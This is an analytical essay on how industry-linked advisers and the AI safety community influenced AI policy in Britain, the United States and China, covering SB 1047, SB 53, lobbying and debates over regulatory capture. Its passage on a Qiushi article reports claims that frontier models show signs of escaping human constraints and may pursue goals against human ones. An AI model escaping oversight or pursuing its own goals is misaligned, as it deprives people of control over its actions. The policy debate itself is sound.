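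China is a better test, because American donors and AI companies have had far less access to its government. On 27 November 2026, the website of Qiushi, the Communist Party's theory journal, published *人工智能全球治理面临哪些现实挑战* (2026), on the practical challenges facing global AI governance. After discussing deepfakes, attacks on water and power systems, and autonomous weapons, the article warned that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints. It also warned that AI might develop goals at odds with human expectations during an "intelligence explosion", which could threaten human survival. Public alarm is unlikely to explain these warnings, because a GovAI review of surveys found that people in China are often more optimistic about AI than Britons or Americans.

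China has also been exposed to foreign thinking on the subject, though. It signed the Bletchley Declaration in 2023. The phrase "intelligence explosion" comes from the British mathematician I. J. Good, who used it in 1965, and Nick Bostrom's work later made it familiar. Chinese newspapers also report warnings from American companies. In September 2026 Global Times covered three Anthropic researchers' fear that AI could destroy humanity within the decade. Cowhig (2026) translated the report for his blog. The following month Nicolas Miailhe, who co-founded the advocacy group AI Safety Connect, spoke at a forum on global governance in Xiong'an, near Beijing. In an interview with the Chinese news site The Paper, *米埃勒：AI若有20%的概率毁灭人类，我们该怎么办？* (2026), he said that China's new AI safety framework listed loss of control among the risks.

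The Qiushi article was not settled policy either. Only two months earlier, China had rejected American "fearmongering", according to Catherine Thorbecke's column *AI Armageddon looks different from China* (The Straits Times, 2026). She thought Beijing was more worried about people using AI to tear society apart.

The Chinese case is fairly good evidence that a government can come to fear human extinction from AI without Open Philanthropy paying for staff in its offices or an AI investor running its taskforce. But it is poor evidence that a government would do so without the ideas spread by people like Bostrom, Bengio and Anthropic's researchers. The journal's warning came three years after Bletchley, so Britain's advisers may have sped up a policy change that events would eventually have prompted anyway.

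### When the advisers changed

Trump's repeal of Biden's order is weak evidence of the advisers' influence. David Sacks took charge of AI policy at the same time, but voters had replaced the president as well as his advisers, and Trump had campaigned on repealing the order. He probably chose Sacks because they already agreed.

In 2026, policy changed under the same president when Anthropic's Mythos model led the White House to arrange more testing. Axios wrote that advances in AI had "forced even the administration's most committed deregulators" to accept exceptions. Sacks had left his post a month earlier, which complicates the comparison, but no one who feared extinction from AI had replaced him. Even after leaving, Sacks reportedly helped persuade Trump to drop a stricter order. This closely fits Kingdon's model, since an event opened the policy window and an adviser influenced which proposal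 was adopted.

Some of the British government's advisers stayed on when Labour took power. Labour promised binding rules for the most powerful models in its 2024 manifesto but has not passed them. Ritchie and colleagues suggest that ministers may have feared losing American investment. Labour did keep the testing institute, and in July 2025 a minister told Parliament that advanced AI "could lead to serious security risks", according to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025). The House of Lords was still discussing superintelligent AI in January 2026 (Westminster Brief's *Superintelligent AI* (2026)). Events may have kept politicians discussing the risks, but so may Hogarth, who was still chairing the institute for most of this time. Matt Clifford also advised both prime ministers, and his advice moved towards growth when the government did, which suggests that politicians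 influenced him at least as much as he influenced them.

Congress returned to the issue in 2026 after several serious cyber incidents. By September, lawmakers from both parties were proposing measures amid fears that developers might lose control of their models, according to *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* (LaCasse, 2026). Common Dreams reported that when Senator Bernie Sanders announced a bill to ban superintelligence, he cited a warning from a researcher who was leaving Anthropic.

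Sanders also held a private briefing for senators with no speakers from the leading AI companies, whereas technology executives had been prominent at the Senate's 2023 forums. The Next Web's *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers* lists Hinton, Max Tegmark and Ajeya Cotra as speakers. Tegmark co-founded the Future of Life Institute with Tallinn and others, and Cotra used to work for Open Philanthropy. Although Sanders wanted to avoid the industry, he relied largely on people from the community that its early investors had helped to fund.

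### How the AI safety community prepared

That community had been preparing for years. In *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues (2024) argue that people interested in effective altruism, existential risk and AI safety have merged into one "epistemic community", with shared values and ways of producing knowledge. They examined four of its activities: web forums and career advice, forecasts of AI progress, technical research, and prize competitions. A student might read Bostrom's *Superintelligence* in a university club, get career advice from the same network and then join an AI company, a think tank or a government office. Sam Bankman-Fried's FTX Future Fund paid for much of the community's expansion in 2022.

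Ahmed and colleagues write that news coverage of existential risk led policymakers in Europe and America to turn to the AI safety community for solutions. On this account, the community advised politicians who were already looking for answers. But the researchers studied how the community sustains itself, and did not examine other groups, such as academics who study bias and other present harms, in any depth. Their work therefore cannot show whether AI safety groups won attention because they were better organised and funded than their rivals or because their subject was topical.

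The AI safety community is still small. Stephen McAleese estimates that it had the equivalent of 1,100 full-time staff in 2025, up from about 400, according to Longterm Wiki's *Field Building and Community*. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* describes how AI safety researchers built their own institutions largely outside universities. This probably helped them produce proposals quickly, but with less academic scrutiny.

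Leicht (2024), in *The End Of The Beginning For AI Policy*, wrote that groups worried about frontier AI worked hard to use the opportunity to influence policy after ChatGPT, but that it proved too small for their ambitions. If they had controlled the agenda, they would presumably have got more of the binding rules they wanted.

### Records that could settle more of the question

Public records can show that an adviser met a minister, or that a phrase appears in both a think tank's paper and a government's, but they rarely show what the government would have done otherwise. Leaders also tend to appoint people they already agree with, so an appointment may result from a change in policy rather than cause it.

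In Britain, the most useful documents would be the notes and drafts that officials wrote between the white paper in March 2023 and the announcement of the summit in June. If officials were already planning a summit on catastrophic risk before Sunak met the company heads on 24 May, the company heads did not give him the idea. If the plan first appears in the minutes of that meeting, they probably did. In Washington, comparing RAND's draft provisions with dated White House versions of Biden's order would show which passages RAND supplied and which officials had already written.

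Meeting logs are easier to obtain but prove less, because they record who attended, not what changed afterwards. Officials could fill some gaps by testifying about options they considered and rejected, but they might misremember or be reluctant to admit that an outsider influenced them.

Most of these papers will stay closed for years. British departments generally transfer records to the National Archives after 20 years, so the summit's records are due there in 2043. Until then, departments can refuse requests for documents about how ministers formed a policy. The public can request Biden's White House records from January 2030, but he can keep confidential advice closed until 2037.

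## Does the advice serve AI companies?

Critics who say that industry-linked advisers served AI companies may mean that talk of extinction draws attention away from harms AI already causes, that safety rules protect large developers from smaller rivals, or that advisers with ties to a company treat it leniently. Each charge needs its own evidence. For example, a licensing law could protect large developers even if everyone who proposed it was independent of them.

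### Extinction and present harms

In a 2023 editorial quoted in *Big bang, low bar*, the journal Nature told people to stop "talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". Its editors thought such talk encouraged countries to race each other and let a small group of technology executives dominate the debate on regulation. The AI Now Institute adds that fears about future systems often drew attention away from enforcing existing laws. Regulators can already use those laws against a company whose software discriminates, even if people disagree about superintelligence. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* extends the argument about distraction to poorer countries, where misinformation was doing damage before chatbots existed.

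Other researchers think AI safety has neglected particular harms. *AI Safety Should Prioritize the Future of Work* (Hazra, Majumder and Chakrabarty, 2025) argues that the field concentrates on misuse and existential risk while AI threatens people's livelihoods. It cites a study that found 21% fewer postings for writing and coding jobs after ChatGPT's release. *Brainrot* (Chalkidis and Søgaard, 2026) raises concerns about addiction to chatbots and about deskilling, the loss of abilities that people stop practising because AI does the work. It found ten papers on threats to cognition or mental health among roughly 18,000 at leading AI conferences in 2025.

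A focus on extinction is probably not the main reason for that neglect, because the most common safety subjects at those conferences were false information and discrimination, which are both present harms. Chalkidis and Søgaard attribute the pattern to what the law requires, what helps sell products, what researchers can easily measure, and the industry's hold over academic research.

### Three experiments on public concern

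Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested whether reading about extinction makes people worry less about present harms in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. They ran three online survey experiments with 10,800 people: 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June. They registered their hypotheses in advance, which makes it harder to report only the results that suit them. Participants came from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research, and the samples were balanced for ideology and gender.

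One group read five headlines and their opening lines about AI as a threat to humanity. A second group read about present harms, a third read about AI's benefits, and a control group read nothing. The researchers had used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of The New York Times, so that the groups' texts would differ in content but not style. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various harms, how likely those harms were within ten years, and how large their impact would be.

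The table gives the effect of the extinction headlines compared with no headlines. The last column is the probability of an effect at least this large if the headlines made no difference, adjusted for the many hypotheses the researchers tested.

| What participants rated | Experiment and scale | Change in average rating | Adjusted probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | February, 1 to 5 | +0.28 | Below 0.01 |
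| | June, 1 to 5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| AI's capability to cause present harms | February, 1 to 5 | +0.18 | Below 0.01 |
| | June, 1 to 5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| Likelihood of present harms | May, 1 to 10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| | June, 1 to 10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of present harms | May, 1 to 10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | June, 1 to 10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

If talk of extinction distracted people from present harms, their ratings of those harms should have fallen. Only one rating fell, in the May experiment, and the larger June experiment did not reproduce the drop. In every group, people thought AI was more capable of causing present harms than existential ones, and that present harms were more likely.

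This is good evidence against a simple form of the distraction argument, but weaker evidence about the effects of years of news coverage, because participants read five headlines and answered questions in the same survey.

Warnings about extinction might instead help companies by leaving the public unmoved. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested messages on 1,063 people and found that concern rose when the message was about jobs, relationships or mental health. They argue that campaigns about extinction have not produced lasting public pressure for regulation. Some of the researchers work for groups that want such pressure, so they had a practical reason to find out which messages work.

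### How legislators spend their time

Surveys of public concern cannot show what governments work on. A survey respondent can rate both kinds of danger as serious, but a committee that spends a day on extinction cannot spend the same day on discrimination. Politicians may also choose subjects that few voters put first, as Rishi Sunak did with his summit. To show that extinction distracted a government from present harms, a researcher would have to measure the hearings, staff, money and laws it devoted to extinction, and then estimate how much of each would otherwise have gone to those harms.

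Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues set out the distraction argument premise by premise in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) and judged it largely unsupported. They point out that California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed several bills on deepfakes in 2024 but vetoed SB 1047, a bill on catastrophic risk. President Biden's executive order also covered bias, fraud and lost jobs. These examples show that politicians did not ignore present harms, but cannot show whether they would have done more without the warnings about existential risk. The researchers accept that some trade-offs are real, since a government that fears extinction might spend less on removing bias from training data. Risto Uuk works at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on existential risk.

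American states provide a more systematic test. In *Regulating AI*, Migineishvili, Thakur and colleagues (2026) read the reports of all 18 state AI committees that had published one and compared them with a database of 65 documents on AI risk, mostly research.

| Risk | Share of the risk literature | Share of state reports |
|---|---|---|
| Discrimination and toxic content | 70% | 61% |
| Misinformation | 46% | 44% |
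| Cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm | 57% | 13% |
| AI pursuing its own goals, against human ones | 48% | None |

If anything crowded out discussion of present harms in these reports, it was AI's economic promise, clearly not extinction. The researchers scored how fully each report discussed AI's benefits and risks in nine areas, and benefits scored much higher. In government services, for instance, benefits earned 30 of a possible 36 points and risks 21. The reports mentioned no risks in agriculture.

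Congress gave extreme AI risks more attention. *US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance* (2024) quotes two groups of senators who addressed these risks in 2024, one led by Chuck Schumer and the other including Mitt Romney. In *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, Leach (2026) studied 15 hours of testimony from six hearings on AI that a Senate Judiciary subcommittee held in 2023 and 2024. She found that the witnesses overwhelmingly represented the technology industry and used their accounts of AI to make some kinds of regulation look infeasible or even un-American. But two of the six hearings dealt with journalism and election deepfakes, so her study is stronger evidence about who shaped the discussion than about whether extinction risk dominated it.

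The charge fits Britain in 2023 best, where the taskforce's first appointments and the summit both gave priority to catastrophic risk. Even there, a House of Lords committee warned ministers against letting exaggerated fears distract them. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) raises a different objection, which applies even if nothing was crowded out. It argues that the case for existential risk is too weak to justify the policy interest it has attracted, and gives the Bletchley summit and SB 1047 as examples of that interest.

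### SB 1047 and the companies that opposed it

California's SB 1047 is a good test of whether safety rules protect large companies, because those companies had to take sides on a bill that nearly became law. State senator Scott Wiener introduced it in February 2024. One of its sponsors was the political arm of the Center for AI Safety, the nonprofit that published the 2023 extinction statement.

The bill used Biden's threshold of 10²⁶ operations but added a second condition, that training the model had cost more than $100 million. According to The Signal (2024), no existing system had cost that much. The main rules would therefore not apply to a start-up with less money, unless it spent more than $10 million adapting someone else's large model.

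Google, Meta and OpenAI lobbied heavily against the bill, although OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had told the Senate in 2023 that regulation was "essential". Elon Musk supported the bill, even though it would have covered his own company, xAI. Anthropic first asked for changes, including limits on the state's power to sue before any harm had occurred. The legislature made many of them, and Dario Amodei then wrote to Newsom that the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs", adding that "we are not certain of this".

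Three of the largest developers opposed the bill, probably because they expected it to cost them money and limit what they could release, rather than because they failed to see that it would help them. Anthropic's changes also weakened the bill, while a company hoping to burden its rivals would have wanted it stronger.

Opponents had a better argument about open models, which developers publish for anyone to download and adapt. Many start-ups built products on models that Meta gave away. If Meta had stopped because of the risk of lawsuits, those start-ups would have had to pay OpenAI, Google or Anthropic for access. The bill could therefore have hurt companies it did not cover, whatever its sponsors intended.

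Dickinson argues more broadly against writing new laws for each technology. He says that legislators cannot foresee how AI will develop, and that existing laws on fraud, negligence and contracts already cover it and treat everyone alike. New rules tend to entrench the companies that help to write them. Metcalf's *AI Safety and Regulatory Capture* (2025) is also about this danger. Dickinson's approach works best for harms that courts can remedy with damages. It offers less protection against a catastrophe, because the company responsible could not compensate everyone, and any lawsuit would come after people had died.

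In September 2024 Newsom vetoed the bill. He said it could burden California's AI companies and that it focused on the largest models when smaller ones might be just as dangerous. Eight Democratic members of Congress had urged him to consider the state's "innovation economy".

### Dan Hendrycks's stake in a testing company

Opponents of SB 1047 also questioned its sponsor's motives. In May 2024, The National Interest's *The Threat of “AI Safety” to American AI Leadership* criticized a "well-financed lobbying effort in the name of 'AI Safety'". Two months later, opponents targeted Dan Hendrycks, the director of the Center for AI Safety, over his role as a co-founder of Gray Swan AI, a new company that tests AI models for weaknesses and sells tools to protect them.

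SB 1047 would have required independent audits every year from 2026. More demand for audits could have brought Gray Swan customers, so Hendrycks had a conflict of interest much like the one Ian Hogarth had through his investments in safety start-ups. After critics raised the conflict, Hendrycks announced that he would give up his shares and advise the company without pay. He challenged the venture capitalists who opposed the bill to do the same with their AI investments.

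He gave up his financial interest in Gray Swan before the legislature voted on the final bill, but he had held shares in the company while his organisation was promoting the bill. The stake is poor evidence that he supported the bill for money, because he had been warning about AI for years. It does show that a safety advocate can profit from regulation even when large developers do not.

### SB 53, the weaker law that passed

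After the veto, Newsom asked a group of academics for advice on regulating frontier AI. One of its leaders was Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist who had opposed SB 1047 and founded World Labs, an AI start-up backed by Andreessen Horowitz. California had therefore replaced a bill sponsored by one industry-linked adviser with a process partly led by another. The group recommended more transparency, outside assessment and protection for whistleblowers. Wiener drew on its report for a new bill, SB 53, which Newsom signed in September 2025.

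| | SB 1047, vetoed in 2024 | SB 53, signed in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Who had the main duties | Developers of models above 10²⁶ operations that cost more than $100 million to train | Developers of models above 10²⁶ operations with annual revenue above $500 million |
| Safety plan | Write one and follow it | Publish one and follow it |
| Outside audits | Every year from 2026 | None |
| Shutting a model down | Developer must be able to do so | No requirement |
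| Release of a dangerous model | Forbidden if the risk of critical harm is unreasonable | Not forbidden; developer publishes a report on the model |
| Reporting serious incidents | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
| Maximum fine | 10% of the cost of the computing used in training, and 30% for later violations | $1 million for each violation |

For a model that cost $1 billion in computing to train, a first violation could have brought a $100 million fine under SB 1047, compared with a maximum of $1 million under SB 53.

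Anthropic endorsed SB 53 three weeks before Newsom signed it. OpenAI had asked him to treat companies as complying with California's rules if they had signed the EU's code of practice or a testing agreement with the federal government. Companies objected less as the rules became weaker. This suggests that their influence made the requirements lighter, though SB 53 may also have been better drafted.

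SB 53 could still favour the largest companies slightly. If complying cost $5 million a year, that would be 1% of revenue for a developer that had just reached $500 million, but only 0.01% for one with $50 billion. This would affect companies big enough to have started training frontier models, but hardly affect ordinary start-ups.

Another Californian bill from 2025, SB 813, would have benefited developers more clearly. According to the AI Now Institute, it would have let companies certify their own models as safe and then use the certificate as a defence in lawsuits over harm. A company that wanted to capture safety policy would have more reason to support a bill like this than a strict one like SB 1047.

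### Political spending and Anthropic's draft bill

Companies have paid far more openly for influence through lobbying and elections than through advisers. The number of lobbyists working on AI in Washington rose by 120% in 2023, and industry hired 85% of them. Transformer's *The “ethics vs safety” fight misses the real enemy* reported that Meta, which opposed regulation, had thirty lobbyists and that IBM had about ten working full-time on AI.

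In August 2025 a political fund called Leading the Future started with commitments of more than $100 million from backers including Andreessen Horowitz and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president. It aimed to help candidates who preferred light national rules to strict state laws. Meta set up its own funds. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, an opposing group that supports candidates who want AI safeguards. Anthropic's rivals and their investors evidently did not share its view of what regulation would do for them, so it is misleading to speak of a single industry interest.

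Anthropic's record became harder to defend in October 2026, when Politico published a confidential AI bill that the company had been circulating in Congress. According to The Next Web, safety advocates called the draft weaker than the main bill already in Congress. It would not have required outside evaluators of AI models to hold a licence, and the government could have blocked a model only by proving to a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. It would also have overridden some state laws.

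The critics had good reason to be concerned. Without licensing, a developer might choose a lenient evaluator. The standard of proof would also be hard to meet in time, because the developer holds most of the evidence. A weak federal law that replaced stricter state laws could leave the public less protected than no federal law would.

Anthropic could reply that it had long said it preferred one national standard, and that courts should check a government's power to ban a product. The Commerce Department had used such a power against the company that June. Anthropic also said it would rewrite the wording on state laws, which it called "not precise enough". Because Congress had not passed the bill, it is better evidence of what Anthropic wanted than of what the company could get Congress to pass.

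### What 17 experts said about company influence

Whether industry ties make advisers lenient is harder to test, because much of their work happens in private. Wei, Ezell and colleagues tried to find out in *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* by holding 17 interviews in January and February 2024 with people who had seen that work. Two were with a current and a former congressional staffer, five with researchers, six with people at American think tanks, advocacy groups and a foundation, and four with people at European ones. No interviewee worked for a company developing general-purpose AI at the time. The interviewer showed them a list of ways an industry can influence policy and asked which were most relevant to AI.

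| Channel | What it means | Interviews |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | Steering which problems and solutions officials consider | 15 |
| Advocacy | Lobbying and taking part in formal consultations | 13 |
| Academic capture | Influencing the researchers who advise officials | 10 |
| Information management | Controlling what officials learn about the technology | 9 |
| Cultural capture through status | Benefiting from officials' respect for prestigious people | 7 |
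| Media capture | Influencing news coverage | 7 |

The revolving door was also on the list, but not among the six channels that experts named most often. The figures count how many experts mentioned a channel, not how much it changed policy, so they don't prove that job moves matter less than agenda-setting. The researchers also found some interviewees through people they knew. Kevin Wei himself was a fellow at RAND, which has received grants from Open Philanthropy.

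Most of the experts did not think companies had already captured American AI policy, although many worried about how much influence the companies had. Most feared that capture would lead to weak rules or none. The experts spoke before the veto of SB 1047 and Donald Trump's return to office, and might have answered differently two years later.

### Safety research as a reason to delay

An adviser who relies on methods that AI companies control could help those companies unintentionally. *Anti-Regulatory AI* (Yew and Judge, 2025) argues that tests of AI models, techniques for aligning them and the release of open models can all steer governments towards voluntary standards. Its example from California is Amodei's letter, in which he called the "nascency" of AI testing "a reason not to legislate too prescriptively, too early". OpenAI had similarly told the US government in 2023 to concentrate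 on developing tests. Companies can make this argument as long as the science is immature, and they employ many of the people who decide when it is ready.

Yew and Judge do not say that the techniques fail to make AI safer. Both had posts at Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI, which works on AI safety, so their criticism came from within the field. Their argument applies to advisers such as Paul Christiano and Markus Anderljung, who recommended testing and had worked with developers. But tests can also support binding rules. SB 1047, for example, would have required developers to assess their models and withhold any that posed an unreasonable risk.

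If companies were using technical knowledge to overwhelm officials, their submissions to regulators might show it. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) analysed 2,664 public comments on 40 federal proposals and requests for information about AI. For comments of equal length, universities, government bodies, civil society groups and trade associations cited 1.7 to 2.4 times as many sources as businesses. Universities cited research articles about eight times as often as businesses. When businesses cited their own research, 64% of it had not been peer-reviewed, compared with 39% for universities.

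Tran and colleagues found little evidence that companies capture regulators through public comments alone. However, companies that can meet officials privately have less need to submit evidence publicly, and trade associations may make the legal arguments for them. The study also measured what people submitted, not whether agencies followed it.

### The November 2026 statement on Anthropic

On 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic listed its shares, the Center for AI Safety published a statement calling the company "not a safe AI company". According to The Next Web, the statement said that Anthropic warned against AI that improves itself while racing to build it first. The organisers also objected to Anthropic's decision in February to drop its commitments to pause unilaterally. The signers included the computer scientist Judea Pearl, the psychologist Steven Pinker and Max Tegmark of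 the Future of Life Institute. The organisers counted more than 1,000 names within a week.

The best case for the signers is that a company known for safety has more influence over safety policy than its rivals, so its failures matter more. Officials may accept a weak rule proposed by Anthropic that they would question if Meta proposed it. On this view, people who share the company's fears are the most likely to trust it too much, and should be the most careful about taking its money or jobs.

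The statement is also evidence against the claim that financial ties make people lenient. Early investors in Anthropic had funded both the Center for AI Safety and Tegmark's institute, but this did not prevent a public attack at a particularly bad time for the company. Hendrycks had also advised a competitor, Musk's xAI, for a salary of one dollar. That is a reason to ask whether his organisation would criticise xAI as readily, but the validity of the complaints about Anthropic does not depend on who made them.

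### The case for advisers who know the companies

Defenders of hiring experts with industry ties can cite the knowledge those experts bring. Wei and colleagues, who studied regulatory capture, still considered some industry participation inevitable and desirable because it gives regulators technical knowledge and information from inside the companies. A former employee may know which safety tests a company skips when rushed, which outsiders could not learn from published reports.

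Leach's study covers a September 2024 Senate hearing, "Insiders' Perspectives", whose witnesses included Helen Toner, a former OpenAI director, and William Saunders, a former OpenAI researcher. Both criticised how companies handled safety and asked for more oversight. A rule against witnesses with past ties to AI companies would have excluded some of the industry's best-informed critics.

This defence is strongest for people who have left a company and given up their shares. It is weaker for someone who still holds shares or hopes to be hired, because criticism could cost that person money. Wei and colleagues recommend that governments and civil society develop their own expertise, with funding independent of the industry. Governments would then depend less on advisers with industry ties, though training enough experts would take years.

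A direct test of leniency would check whether advisers with industry ties recommend weaker rules than advisers without them who hold similar views on AI risk. Governments would have to publish more of the advice they receive before anyone could do this well. The known examples are mixed. RAND's Jeff Alstott asked for stricter rules than Biden adopted, while Cédric O opposed binding rules that would have applied to his own company.

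### Two opposite meanings of capture

People who accuse each other of capture often want opposite policies. For David Sacks and Andreessen Horowitz, capture means that large developers use fear to obtain rules that hold back their rivals, so they want fewer rules. The AI Now Institute sees industry influence in voluntary standards and defeated bills, so it wants binding rules. *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026) goes further and describes the companies' influence as a growing threat to the rule of law. Some safety advocates also think that industry influence weakens regulation. A post on the forum LessWrong, *reverse regulatory capture*, gives OpenAI's lobbying to weaken the EU's rules as an example.

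One side would have seen the passage of SB 1047 as regulatory capture, while the other sees its veto that way. Google, Meta and OpenAI opposed the bill, which supports the second view. But a policy that companies want can also be good for the public. If SB 1047 would have ended the release of useful open models without making a catastrophe less likely, Newsom was right to veto it, even though the companies wanted him to.

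The statement on Anthropic also united people with different aims. Its signers ranged from safety researchers to accelerationists, who want AI to advance faster. They could agree that the company did not deserve its reputation, but a safety researcher would probably want the government to restrain Anthropic and its rivals, while an accelerationist might want officials to stop listening to Anthropic's warnings.
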